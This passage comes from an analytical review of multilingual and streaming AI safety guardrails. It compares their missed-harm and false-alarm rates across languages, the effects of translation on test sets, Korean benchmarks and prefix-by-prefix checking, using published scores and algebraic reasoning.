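|---|---|---|
| English | 92.4 | 97.2 |
| French | 87.2 | 70.4 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 70.8 |
| Italian | 80.4 | 73.1 |
| Portuguese | 80.2 | 81.6 |
| German | 79.0 | 82.8 |
| Thai | 75.0 | 81.0 |
| Hindi | 72.8 | 85.0 |

With 500 responses per language, each of these figures could be off by three or four points by chance. Chance could therefore explain the order of Llama Guard 3's results in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, but its loss of nearly 20 points in Hindi is far too large for that. X-Guard's accuracy is 97.2% in English and averages 70.4% over the full multilingual test. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced its low scores in several languages to failures in its translation step.

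### Missing harm and flagging harmless text

A fall in F1 does not show whether a guardrail is missing more harm or flagging more harmless text. Few of these studies publish the error rates by language, but some of the rates can still be calculated.

XSafety contains only unsafe prompts, so recall follows directly from F1:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

By this formula, MD-Judge caught about 41% of the unsafe prompts in English and 17% in other languages, so its problem is clearly missed harm. Aegis-Defensive caught about 51% in English and 58% in other languages. However, Yang and colleagues found that it also had a high false positive rate in low-resource languages on the Aegis prompts, which do include harmless ones. It flagged text more readily in languages it handled less well, which raised its score on a test without harmless prompts.

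Another experiment suggests that MD-Judge relied on English cues. When Yang and colleagues put an English jailbreak instruction before harmful requests in other languages, MD-Judge's F1 was 99.6. Its F1 fell to 13.2 when the instruction was also in another language. The two tests used different jailbreaks, so language may not explain the whole difference.

WildGuard's 17.3 in Arabic on RTP-LX is also mostly missed harm, and a little algebra shows why. For a given recall, F1 is lowest when the guardrail flags every safe text as well. That worst case sets a ceiling on recall, where π is again the share of texts that are unsafe:

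recall ≤ F1 / (π × (2 − F1))

If at least half of the prompts are toxic, WildGuard caught at most about 19% of them, regardless of how many false alarms it raised. Its Korean score of 52.9 could come from either missed toxic prompts or false alarms.

The available error rates suggest that the Llama Guard models err mostly by missing harmful text. On the English responses from Upadhayay and Behzadan, Llama Guard 3 missed 12% of the unsafe ones and flagged only 2% of the safe ones. On XSafety, its recall was about 27% in English and about 25% in other languages. A guardrail that flags so little text in English probably loses accuracy in other languages by missing more harmful text, though its false positive rate may rise too.

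X-Guard is the one guardrail here with both error rates published for English and for the other languages together. It fails in both ways.

| X-Guard | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 4% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 23% |
| Balanced error rate | 2.5 | 29 |

In languages other than English, missed harm increases more than false alarms do, but the false alarms would do more damage in ordinary use. If 1% of answers were unsafe, about half of X-Guard's flags would be correct in English and about 3% in the other languages.

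Qwen3Guard's small losses depend on which mode the operator chooses. In strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, the 8-billion-parameter Gen version loses about 8 points on RTP-LX between English and the thirty less common languages. In loose mode it loses 31, from 74.8 to 43.9. Even in Japanese, where strict mode loses less than a point, loose mode loses 21. Loose mode can only remove flags, so a fall this large means that many of the removed flags were correct. Outside English, the guardrail apparently still flags these prompts but more often labels them "controversial" instead of unsafe. An operator who chose loose mode to reduce false alarms would bring back much of the language gap. On PolyGuard's responses, the loss is less than two points in either mode.

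*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports both failures in the development of one model, a guardrail for prompts released in July 2026. Its successor, HaloGuard 2.0, judges responses. In early tests, the first model missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English. The developers then added translated harmful prompts to the training data but did not translate the harmless ones. As a result, the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

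The developers translated each harmful prompt, together with a harmless one on the same subject, into 46 languages, so that a prompt's language gives no clue to its label. They claim state-of-the-art results on English and multilingual prompts. On seven prompt benchmarks, the smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average false positive rate of 4.3% and false negative rate of 9.5%.

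### What translation does to a test

Machine translation can distort these scores in either direction. If the translation softens a threat or leaves out the dangerous step, the text may no longer be harmful, but it keeps its "unsafe" label. A guardrail that correctly passes it is then marked wrong, and the language gap looks larger than it is. Translated text can also be easier to judge than what people actually type, because it tends to be more formal and contains few of the slang terms and local references that appear in real use.

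*HaloGuard 1.0* describes serious translation errors in its training data. One translation model refused a request in Swahili, and the refusal entered the data as the translated prompt because a filter for English refusals missed it. Another model fell into repetitive loops in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. The developers then filtered the data, but a test set translated the same way without such filters would contain these errors too. Yang and colleagues relied on Google Translate alone and acknowledge that this may have introduced errors, so the largest losses they report, in Bengali and Swahili, are also the least certain.

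The evidence for Japanese is better. Seven people labelled 200 of the translated items from Kavumba and colleagues, and their labels matched the English ones on 87.5% of the responses and 79.5% of the prompts. The remaining disagreement may not come from the translation, because the Japanese raters agreed with one another about as well as the original annotators had in English. Many of the items are probably debatable in any language.

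We can also compare two translations of what appears to be the same test. PolyGuard draws mostly on WildGuard's data, and the 1,725 items in WildGuardTest times 17 languages is 29,325, which is close to PolyGuard's 29,000 samples. The English scores on the two sets are also nearly identical. If the items are the same, two teams translated them into Japanese independently, and the difference between the Japanese scores shows the effect of the translator. The figures are F1 on responses.

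| Guardrail | Japanese, PolyGuard's translation | Japanese, WildGuardTestJP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 45.2 | 42.4 | −2.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65.8 | 64.3 | −1.5 |
| WildGuard | 68.0 | 67.1 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 76.9 | 77.1 | +0.2 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 72.6 | 75.0 | +2.4 |

Changing the translation moves a score by up to three points. The English-centred guardrails lose points on both translations, and slightly more on the newer one. Qwen3Guard's loss is no bigger than the effect of the translation, so the scores don't show whether it is really worse at judging Japanese responses than English ones. PolyGuard-Qwen loses about five points on PolyGuard's translation and three on the newer one, so its loss is probably real but small.

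The test itself may also cause some of the apparent differences between languages. On RTP-LX, Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B scores 91.3 in Japanese but 75.3 in Indonesian, although Indonesian makes up more of its training data. PolyGuard-Qwen, which a different team trained on different data, scores 90.2 and 74.6. When two strong guardrails drop to about the same score in one language, the test's labels or wording are a likely cause. The same may apply to Korean, where the two score 86.2 and 86.9.

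### Tests that did not start in English

Collecting test texts in each language instead of translating them avoids the translation problem, but the texts then have no English counterparts to compare against. A low score could therefore be due to the language, the choice of texts or the policy.

Aya Redteaming is a set of harmful prompts in eight languages, labelled by human annotators. *AprielGuard*, a paper by ServiceNow's developers, reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 62% of these prompts, Llama Guard 4 caught 44%, AprielGuard caught 88%, and Qwen3Guard 8B caught 94% in strict mode and 76% in loose mode. The same guardrails caught between 95% and 99% of a set of 100 English prompts about plainly dangerous subjects. The Aya prompts may be harder for reasons other than language. Because they are all harmful, the high scores don't show that a guardrail would leave harmless text alone.

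Policy differences distort the Qwen Team's Chinese results more seriously, making the loss due to language look larger than it is. Llama Guard 3's average F1 on prompts is 79.4 in English and 45.6 in Chinese, an apparent loss of 34 points. However, the Chinese average includes the team's own set of politically sensitive texts, on which Llama Guard 3 scores 19.8 and Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B scores 88.6. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard to follow a policy that has a category for false political claims. On the two sets that appear in both languages, Llama Guard 3 averages 65.1 in English and 58.5 in Chinese, so the loss due to language is closer to 7 points than to 34.

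Even a translated test can mix up policies. *PL-Guard* (2025), a paper on safety classification in Polish, points out that PolyGuard relies heavily on machine-translated data and that its developers automatically converted WildGuard's risk categories into Llama Guard's. Errors in that conversion would affect scores for naming the harm category more than scores for the safe-or-unsafe verdicts discussed here.

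### Wrong labels and interested testers

Benchmark labels can be wrong in the original English, before the prompts are translated. HaloGuard's developers reviewed their model's apparent errors and concluded that most of the harmful prompts it seemed to miss were harmless prompts that had been mislabeled. If that held evenly across their benchmarks, the model's true miss rate would be below about 5% instead of 9.5%.

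There is reason to be cautious about this audit because the developers were judging their own model and reviewed only its failures. Such a review can find wrong labels that lowered the model's score, but it misses those that raised the score because the model made the same mistake. In a fair audit, reviewers would relabel a random sample without seeing any verdicts.

Wrong labels in the English test affect the gap between languages less than the scores themselves, because the translated versions keep the same wrong labels. Random label errors still shrink the difference between two scores, so the English-centred guardrails may lose somewhat more accuracy in other languages than measured.

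Nearly all the good multilingual results come from the guardrails' own developers. Qwen3Guard has the best outside confirmation. Kavumba and colleagues, who had a competing model, measured 77.1 on Japanese responses, almost exactly what the Qwen Team reported for Japanese on PolyGuard's set. X-Guard has no comparable check. A jury of language models, including Llama Guard 2, labelled both its training data and its test data, so a guardrail that labels texts the way the jury does would score well.

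PolyGuard's results on WildGuard's items also deserve somewhat less weight, because its developers trained it mostly on data from the same source. It does much worse on XSTest, whose safe responses resemble unsafe ones. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives PolyGuard-Qwen an F1 of 63.4 on XSTest responses in English and 54.2 in Chinese, compared with 92.1 and 88.2 for Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B in strict mode. PolyGuard's accuracy holds up fairly well across languages on familiar material, but that doesn't mean it judges responses well.

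### Where the gap has closed

The best multilingual guardrails have closed most of the gap with English on complete responses in widely used languages. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B scores within two points of its English result in Chinese, Arabic, Spanish, French, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Russian, as does its average across PolyGuard's eight other languages. PolyGuard-Qwen scores about the same in Arabic as in English, and four to seven points lower in the other seven languages named above. AprielGuard's results are similar for western European languages, though only its developers have reported them.

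The loss on prompts varies more between languages. Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, again in strict mode, scores within two points of its English result on RTP-LX in Japanese, Russian, French and Chinese. It is three to six points behind in Spanish, Arabic, Italian and Korean, 17 behind in Indonesian, and eight behind on average in the thirty less common languages. That average could easily include a few languages in which the guardrail barely works.

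Only some models have made these gains. Operators who installed Llama Guard 4 in 2025 got larger accuracy losses in most languages than with the version it replaced. The gap remains widest in the languages with the least test data. The Qwen Team claims support for 119 languages, but its published tests cover prompts in about 40 of them and responses in 17.

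## What happens to the scores when the same guardrails read a stream?

The best multilingual guardrails nearly match their English scores in Korean, Arabic and several other languages, but only on finished answers. Lee and colleagues ran the same ready-made guardrails on the same Korean answers twice, once whole and once as the text grew, which isolates the effect of streaming. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored more than three F1 points higher on the stream, while Kakao's Kanana Safeguard scored three points lower on one test set and six lower on the other.

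### Two Korean test sets and one protocol

Kor Ethical QA consists of 14,573 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same sensitive question, but one is labelled safe and the other unsafe. A guardrail that reacts only to the subject of the question will therefore flag both answers or neither, and its BER will be close to 50.

Lee and colleagues merged the dataset's 33 original categories into 17. Sexual content, racial discrimination and gender discrimination together make up nearly half of the answers, while fraud has 24 and sexual violence has four. A score on the whole set therefore depends heavily on how a guardrail judges sexual content and discrimination.

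MrBananaHuman's dataset *kor_ethical_question_answer*, hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains one data file and a 33-byte README, which is too short to explain who wrote the answers, who labelled them or what policy the labels follow. The data file is named "train", so other developers may have trained models on it, although Lee and colleagues used it only for testing.

KT's own test set has 7,342 answers to questions designed to provoke harmful replies, again half safe and half unsafe. It follows KT's safety policy, with 568 to 768 answers in each of the policy's eleven categories. KT keeps the set private, so nobody else can repeat the test. The policy also puts other companies' guardrails at a disadvantage. For example, 9% of the unsafe answers belong to a category for chatbots that claim to have feelings or human traits, and Meta's policy for Llama Guard 3 has no such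 category.

In the full-text test, the guardrail judges the complete answer once. In the streaming test, it judges the first 100 characters, then the first 200, and so on, ending with the complete answer. The test stops at the first "unsafe" verdict, and the answer counts as flagged. Lee and colleagues set every model's temperature to zero, so it always chooses the highest-scoring token and should always give the same text the same verdict.

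### Whole answers and streamed answers compared

The table shows each score on whole answers, followed by the score on the same answers when streamed. The figures for Llama Guard 3 and Kanana Safeguard come from Lee and colleagues. ShieldGemma's streamed scores come from *Content Binary Guard*, the Hugging Face model card that KT published under its account name, K-intelligence, for a guardrail it released in September 2025. The card gives F1 and BER for ShieldGemma but no FNR or FPR.

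| Test set | Guardrail | F1 | BER | FNR (%) | FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kor Ethical QA | Llama Guard 3 | 83.29 → 86.45 | 14.32 → 12.16 | 28.61 → 22.47 | 0.03 → 1.84 |
| Kor Ethical QA | Kanana Safeguard | 80.20 → 73.94 | 24.46 → 35.08 | 0.94 → 0.47 | 47.98 → 69.69 |
| Kor Ethical QA | ShieldGemma | 81.50 → 69.03 | 17.88 → 29.18 | not given | not given |
| KT's own set | Llama Guard 3 | 82.05 → 85.64 | 15.23 → 12.63 | 30.37 → 24.71 | 0.08 → 0.54 |
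| KT's own set | Kanana Safeguard | 93.45 → 90.38 | 6.27 → 9.92 | 10.65 → 6.89 | 1.88 → 12.94 |
| KT's own set | ShieldGemma | 63.79 → 52.61 | 26.76 → 32.36 | not given | not given |

On Kor Ethical QA, Llama Guard 3 caught about 895 more unsafe answers when it read a stream, but its false alarms rose from about 4 to 268. Kanana caught about 68 more unsafe answers and raised about 3,160 more false alarms, or 46 for each extra unsafe answer it caught.

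All three guardrails have F1 scores between 80 and 84 on whole answers from Kor Ethical QA, but on streamed text two of them are more than 12 points apart. An operator choosing among them by their whole-answer scores would not have foreseen this gap.

### Why streaming can only add flags

The last check in a stream covers the complete answer, so a guardrail that always gives the same verdict on the same text will flag every answer it flagged in the full-text test, and may flag more. Recall and the false positive rate can therefore rise or stay the same, but not fall.

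The published error rates fit this rule. Lee and colleagues tested the two ready-made guardrails and four that KT had modified, each on both sets. In all twelve comparisons, the false negative rate fell and the false positive rate rose.

F1 can rise or fall under streaming, because it rises with recall and falls as FPR rises. On Kor Ethical QA, Llama Guard 3 had missed more than a quarter of the unsafe answers and flagged almost none of the safe ones, so streaming had plenty of room to raise its recall. Kanana had missed fewer than 1% of the unsafe answers, and its FPR rose by 21.7 points. Even if streaming had caught all the missed answers, an FPR rise of 1.4 points would have cancelled the gain in F1.

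Whether a guardrail misses too many unsafe answers or flags too many safe ones doesn't reliably predict whether streaming will help it. On KT's own set, Kanana missed 10.65% of the unsafe answers and flagged only 1.88% of the safe ones when it read whole answers. It had many more misses to recover than false alarms, but its F1 still fell when it read the answers as a stream.

The missing factor is how well the added flags separate unsafe answers from safe ones. Let a be the share of previously missed unsafe answers that streaming catches, and b the share of previously passed safe answers that it flags. With R for recall and FPR both taken from the full-text test, F1 on a balanced set rises if

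a / b > R × (1 − FPR) / ((1 − R) × (1 + FPR))

The right-hand side is large when a guardrail has few misses left to recover. The figures below come from applying this formula to the error rates from Lee and colleagues.

| Guardrail and test set | Missed unsafe answers newly caught (a) | Passed safe answers newly flagged (b) | Actual ratio a / b | Ratio needed for F1 to rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
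| Llama Guard 3, Kor Ethical QA | 21% | 1.8% | 12 | 2.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, KT's own set | 19% | 0.5% | 40 | 2.3 |
| Kanana Safeguard, Kor Ethical QA | 50% | 42% | 1.2 | 37 |
| Kanana Safeguard, KT's own set | 35% | 11% | 3.1 | 8.1 |

Llama Guard 3's extra flags are fairly selective. On Kor Ethical QA, the model was 12 times as likely to flag a prefix of an unsafe answer it had missed as a prefix of a safe answer it had passed. On KT's set the ratio was 40, but that figure is less certain because it depends on only about 17 new false alarms.

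On Kor Ethical QA, Kanana's extra flags are about as likely to fall on a safe answer as on an unsafe one. On KT's set they are more selective, but not enough to improve F1. A guardrail that already catches 89% of unsafe answers has to judge fragments very accurately before extra checks can raise its F1.

### The gain disappears when unsafe answers are rare

Llama Guard 3's improvement also depends on the test sets being half unsafe. With π again the share of answers that are unsafe, streaming raises F1 only when

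π / (1 − π) > (R × FPR′ − R′ × FPR) / (R′ − R)

where R′ and FPR′ are the streamed rates. With Llama Guard 3's rates on Kor Ethical QA, the break-even point is about 17% unsafe answers. With its rates on KT's set, it is about 5%.

If 1% of answers were unsafe and Llama Guard 3's error rates on Kor Ethical QA held, streaming would lower its F1 from about 82 to 43. In every 10,000 answers, the model would flag six more unsafe ones and about 180 more safe ones. The share of its flags that are correct would fall from about 96% to 30%.

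The 96% is based on only about four false alarms in the full-text test, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower. But the direction of the change is clear enough. The measurements show a three-point gain on a balanced set but imply a large loss on a realistic one.

The three-point gain is a poor reason to expect better classification in deployment. An operator may still want the streaming checks, because F1 doesn't measure the delay or exposure that comes with judging only finished answers.

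### ShieldGemma's streamed scores break the rule

ShieldGemma's F1 falls by more than 12 points on Kor Ethical QA, the largest loss in the table. Its scores are also inconsistent with the streaming protocol that KT describes.

The model card omits recall and FPR, but on a balanced set F1 and BER determine both. The definition of BER gives FPR = 2 × BER − 1 + R. Putting this into F1 = 2R / (1 + R + FPR) leaves

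F1 = R / (R + BER)

so R = F1 × BER / (1 − F1), with all three written as fractions. For Llama Guard 3 and Kanana, this formula reproduces the published recall to within about a tenth of a point.

ShieldGemma's reported recall on Kor Ethical QA falls from 78.8% on whole answers to 65.0% on streamed ones. The implied false positive rate rises from 14.5% to 23.4%, as the rule allows, but recall should not have fallen, because the last streaming check should have covered exactly the same text as the whole-answer test. At least 2,000 unsafe answers that ShieldGemma flagged in the whole-answer test must have gone unflagged in the streaming test.

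The recall implied by the published scores also falls on KT's own dataset, from 47.1% to 35.9%, while the false positive rate stays below 1%. Rounding in those scores is far too small to explain either fall.

The cause is unknown. Skipping the final check on the complete answer could lower recall in this way, as could using different instructions or settings. K-intelligence describes the same 100-character steps and 0.5 threshold for every model on the card, and the card's sample code includes a final check. Lee and colleagues report a full-text F1 for ShieldGemma on KT's set that matches the card's, but they don't report a streamed score.

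ShieldGemma's streamed scores are not good evidence of how streaming affects the model until KT publishes the individual verdicts or another team repeats the run. The full-text scores don't have this problem.

### False alarms accumulate with the number of checks

Both Korean sets are mild tests of streaming because their answers are short. KT's 7,342 answers yield 18,261 prefixes, an average of about 2.5 checks per answer. Kor Ethical QA averages 1.7, so its average answer is at most about 170 characters long.

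At least 29% of Kor Ethical QA's answers are short enough to be checked only once, so streaming cannot change the verdict on them. Kanana's 3,160 extra false alarms therefore all came from longer answers, and its FPR on those must have risen by more than the overall FPR did, unless nearly all the short answers are unsafe.

A chatbot that explains something in detail can easily write 2,000 characters, which would mean 20 checks. Suppose a guardrail has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe answer at each check. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

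1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰ = 18%

If the errors coincide completely, so that the guardrail flags either every prefix of an answer or none, the chance stays at 1%.

Real guardrails should fall somewhere between these limits. Consecutive prefixes share most of their text. At the 20th check, the guardrail would read 2,000 characters, 1,900 of which it had already judged, so if it passed the answer at the 19th check, it will probably pass it again. The early checks overlap less, since the second covers twice as much text as the first.

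On the Korean data, Llama Guard 3's false positive rate (FPR) rose from 0.03% on whole answers to 1.84% on streamed ones, with an average of only 0.7 extra checks per answer. Errors on different checks of the same answer therefore can't always coincide, since the two rates would then be equal.

The chance of an error also differs between checks. If about half of the 20,546 incomplete prefixes in Kor Ethical QA come from safe answers, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged between 2% and 3% of those safe prefixes, compared with 0.03% of complete safe answers. Repeated checking matters mainly because it makes the guardrail judge unfinished text, which it does much less reliably.

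It is hard to predict from this how quickly false alarms would accumulate over 20 checks. Later prefixes contain more context and may be easier to judge, but a long answer also has more places where a cut could make harmless text look harmful. Lee and colleagues don't report error rates by answer length. More checks on the same answers seem to add false alarms, since FPR rose for both ready-made guardrails when they checked every 50 characters.

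Longer answers give a guardrail more chances to catch harm, so recall may also rise. Kanana's recall on Kor Ethical QA has almost no room to rise, because the model already misses fewer than 1% of unsafe answers when it reads the whole text.

### Harmless answers with alarming words

Lee and colleagues also ran both tests on their set of 108 safe answers. They had held these out from a collection of 1,012 examples and trained their own guardrails on the rest.

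| Guardrail | Accuracy, whole | Accuracy, streamed | False alarms, whole | False alarms, streamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.1% | 88.9% | 1 | 12 |
| Kanana Safeguard | 75.9% | 63.9% | 26 | 39 |

Streaming added 11 false alarms for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Kanana. With only 108 answers, the true increase for either guardrail could plausibly be about 6 to 20 percentage points. The set is too small to show which guardrail's false alarms increase more with streaming, though Kanana clearly flags more of these answers in both tests.

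Lee and colleagues suggest that such false alarms can arise when a chatbot repeats the user's question in its answer and the guardrail reacts to a word in the quotation. One of their training examples asks how to make a festival crowd "burn" with excitement. If an answer to such a question opens by quoting it, the first 100 characters may contain the alarming word and little of the harmless advice that follows. Streaming would then make the problem worse, because the guardrail has to judge the quotation with little surrounding text.

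Kanana's streamed FPR is 36% on these 108 answers but 70% on the safe answers in Kor Ethical QA, even though only the 108 answers have deliberately misleading wording. Llama Guard 3's streamed FPR is higher on the 108 answers, at 11%, than on Kor Ethical QA, where it is under 2%. Sensitivity to individual words therefore cannot explain all of these errors.

### Newer guardrails on streamed text in other languages

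A non-exhaustive search found no later streamed results on Kor Ethical QA. Several developers of newer streaming guardrails have tested them mainly or only in English. For its tests on model responses, *NExT-Guard* uses the English datasets SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0. In *Kelp*, Li and colleagues built part of their streaming benchmark using only English prompts from S-Eval, a collection of jailbreak prompts in Chinese and English.

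Newer Korean work has mostly tested guardrails on complete texts. *SGuard-v1* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-billion-parameter guardrail from the Korean company Samsung SDS, trained for English and Korean. On Samsung's private Korean test set, its F1 is 90.0, compared with 89.6 for Kanana Safeguard and 82.7 for Llama Guard 4. These full-text scores suggest that Kanana's full-text F1 of 80.20 on Kor Ethical QA is unusually low for it, since it scores about 90 or higher on both companies' private sets.

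The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has the broadest comparison of whole and streamed responses across languages. The figures below extend the earlier comparison of English and Korean to more languages. Each is the Stream version's F1 minus the Gen version's on PolyGuard's responses, in strict mode. The last column is the average for eight other languages.

| Model size | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish | French | Italian | Japanese | Korean | Russian | Eight others |
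|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +0.4 | −1.8 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −1.0 | −2.1 | −5.8 | −5.7 | −1.4 | −4.0 |
| 4 billion | −3.2 | −1.4 | −2.7 | −3.7 | −2.9 | −1.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 | −2.3 | −2.9 |
| 8 billion | −1.8 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −3.9 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −2.7 |

Japanese and Korean scores drop the most in the smallest and largest models. This fits the idea that unfinished sentences are harder to judge in languages that put the verb last. A shortage of training data is a less likely explanation for Korean, since only Chinese and English have more examples in the Gen version's training set.

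The 4-billion-parameter model doesn't show this pattern, and its score drops most in Spanish. PolyGuard's set also has only about 284 unsafe responses in each language, so chance could move a score by two or three points. The word-order hypothesis is still reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak.

These losses cannot be compared directly with Lee and colleagues' Korean results. Gen and Stream are separate models, so the rule that streaming can only add flags does not apply. Stream could be missing more harm, raising more false alarms, or both, and the Qwen Team does not publish error rates by language.

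The Qwen Team puts the average loss from streaming at around two points. Its averages use the better of strict and loose mode for each test set, which an operator cannot do with live traffic. On the team's set of politically sensitive Chinese responses, the 8-billion-parameter Stream version scores 90.9 in strict mode, slightly above Gen's 90.4, but only 70.5 in loose mode, where Gen scores 85.3. Streaming lowers the loose-mode scores of the two smaller models by between 15 and 20 points on the same set. An operator who chose loose mode to avoid interrupting borderline answers would lose much more on responses like these than the two-point average.

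*HaloGuard 2.0* reports newer streamed results on the same PolyGuard responses, this time with error rates. Its multilingual model has 0.8 billion parameters and flags a response after three consecutive tokens score above a threshold. The F1 for Korean alone is 82.5.

| Language or group | FPR | FNR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 4.6% | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.2% | 5.8% | 85.5 |
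| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 6.0% | 7.5% | 83.1 |
| Arabic | 6.2% | 7.4% | 82.7 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 12.0% | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 12.8% | 22.2% | 64.2 |

The loss is severe in Hindi, where the guardrail misses nearly five times as large a share of unsafe responses as in English and raises almost three times as many false alarms. The Qwen Team reports Hindi and Thai only as part of an average for eight languages, which could hide similar losses.

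The average F1 across all 17 languages is 83.1, compared with 75.8 for the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model. Part of that lead probably comes from tuning, because the developers examined their model's failures on PolyGuard's test set and generated new training data from them. Before this correction, the model's average F1 was 64.9. The developers also used PolyGuard's training data, which contains none of the test responses, but a model corrected for its mistakes on a test usually does better on that test than on new text.

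The differences between languages are harder to explain. Only the English data had labels marking where harm begins, and the developers trained the model to treat every unsafe response in PolyGuard's data as unsafe from its first token. They also don't report full-text scores for the same model, so the Hindi loss could come from the language, from streaming or from both together.

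## Why do guardrails misjudge answers to ethical questions in another language?

Limited knowledge of Korean can't fully explain a guardrail's errors in Korean, because the same guardrail can be accurate on one set of Korean answers and unreliable on another. When Lee and colleagues tested Kanana Safeguard, which Kakao trained for Korean, it wrongly flagged 1.88% of the safe answers in KT's own set and 47.98% of those in Kor Ethical QA. It judged complete answers in both tests, so streaming didn't cause the difference.

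Llama Guard 3, by contrast, hardly ever flags a safe Korean answer, but it misses about 30% of the unsafe ones in both sets.

The answers in Kor Ethical QA come in pairs, so the error rates imply that Kanana flagged both answers in at least 47% of the pairs and that Llama Guard 3 passed both in at least 28%. The two models fail for different reasons, and making both more cautious would help Llama Guard 3 but make Kanana worse.

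### Different policies

Some of Llama Guard 3's misses may reflect Meta's policy. Kor Ethical QA has categories for gambling and addiction, which together contain 1,519 unsafe answers, but Meta's policy has no category for either. Under Meta's rules, the model may be right to pass an answer that encourages someone to spend the evening at a casino.

But these two categories can't explain most of the misses. Llama Guard 3 missed about 4,170 unsafe answers in Kor Ethical QA. Even if it missed every answer about gambling and addiction, it must also have missed about 20% of the rest.

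Discrimination could account for more, since 30% of the unsafe answers fall into four discrimination categories. Meta defines hate as text that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race or sex. An answer that advises a manager to prefer male applicants is discriminatory but may not meet that definition.

Lee and colleagues don't report error rates by category, so the size of this effect is unknown, but another of their results suggests it is limited. They combined Llama Guard 3's safety training with a model that had more training in Korean, and kept Meta's policy. The new guardrail missed under 10% of the unsafe answers in Kor Ethical QA. Weak Korean therefore probably caused many of the original misses, although combining models can also change how readily a guardrail flags text.

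Policy differences may matter more on KT's own set. About 17% of the unsafe answers in that set concern political and religious neutrality or chatbots that claim human traits, and Meta's policy has no close equivalent for either. If Llama Guard 3 missed all of these, they would make up 57% of its misses there. Llama Guard 3's similar miss rates on the two sets could have different causes.

Kanana's false alarms are harder to attribute to policy because many of them fall outside sexual content, the largest category in Kor Ethical QA. A strict policy might prohibit even a careful discussion of sex, but if Kanana flagged every safe answer in that category, it must still have flagged a third of the safe answers in the other categories.

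*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), a study from Taiwan, has more direct evidence of a policy mismatch. It tested guardrails on 665 prompts in Taiwanese usage and examined the errors. Qwen3Guard in strict mode flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for the chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine, which the Taiwanese annotators considered ordinary civic discussion. Qwen3Guard appears to have identified the subject correctly but applied a stricter rule than the annotators did.

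### Safe answers that name the harm

A safe answer often mentions the harm it rejects, because it repeats the question, describes the consequences or explains why the act is wrong. A guardrail that responds mainly to the topic would flag both the safe and the harmful answer, as Kanana did in about half of the pairs in Kor Ethical QA.

Kanana also flagged 24% of the 108 harmless answers with alarming words, but a model could judge these well and still misjudge answers to ethical questions, because the two require different skills. In the festival crowd example, the guardrail has to recognise that "burn" has a harmless meaning. In an answer that condemns arson, "burn" has its usual meaning, and the guardrail has to recognise that the speaker opposes the act.

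This doesn't explain why Kanana did so well on KT's own set, where the questions also invite harmful replies. The reason may be the form of the safe answers. Lee and colleagues give a refusal as an example of a safe answer in their training data, and they say they chose safe answers that were easy to distinguish. If they chose the safe test answers the same way, many may be plain refusals, which rarely need to discuss the harm.

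Guardrails seem to recognise refusals in Korean much more easily than they judge harm. *ksafeguard-8b*, a 2026 model card from the Korean developer MarkrAI, reports separate scores for the two tasks on Korean translations of WildGuard's test data. The English-centred WildGuard has an F1 of 0.955 for spotting refusals, almost equal to the 0.960 of MarkrAI's Korean guardrail, K-SafeGuard. For judging whether a response is harmful, WildGuard scores 0.808 and K-SafeGuard 0.917.

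Answer length may also contribute, because a short answer that names a harm has less room to condemn it. Based on the number of prefixes in each set, safe answers average between 188 and 288 characters in KT and between 89 and 189 in Kor Ethical QA.

These explanations fit the scores, but nobody has tested them on Kanana. Kor Ethical QA is public, so researchers could sort its safe answers into refusals, condemnations and neutral explanations, then compare the false positive rates. They could also reverse an answer's stance while changing as few words as possible. If a guardrail labels both versions the same way, it is probably responding to the subject rather than the stance.

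### Answers without their question

Some answers are harmful only because of the question they respond to, and a guardrail that is given only the answer doesn't have enough information to classify them. For example, "Yes, most people wouldn't mind" is harmless if the user asked about bringing a dog to a picnic but harmful if the user asked about filming strangers in a changing room.

Lee and colleagues say they tested guardrails on the chatbot's response alone, and they trained their own guardrails on responses without the questions. To compare ShieldGemma with a modified version, they used a template with a place for the user's question, but they don't say whether they filled it in.

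Judging answers without their questions probably causes few of the errors on Kor Ethical QA. One of KT's guardrails, trained only on answers, missed 3.96% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 0.46% of the safe ones when given the full text of each answer. Most of the answers must therefore contain enough information to tell whether they are labeled safe or unsafe.

A guardrail trained on questions and answers together can still perform worse when a tester gives it only one of the two. Where the text appears in the input could also matter. KT instructs its own guardrails to "Check if the user message contains unsafe content", even though the text is a chatbot's answer. Lee and colleagues say they used minimal instructions for Kanana too. If Kanana received the answers as user messages, it may have judged them as requests, and under Kakao's policy a request about theft can be unsafe when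 an answer on the same subject would be acceptable. This is speculation, and the same set-up produced very few false alarms on KT's own set.

Running each guardrail on the same answers with and without the questions would isolate the effect of the question. Newer systems often include it. *SentGuard* judges the question together with the part of the answer written so far, and K-SafeGuard needs both texts before it judges a response. But a guardrail that sees the question may react to a harmful question even when the answer is safe, as HaloGuard's developers found.

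### Idioms that sound violent or drug-related

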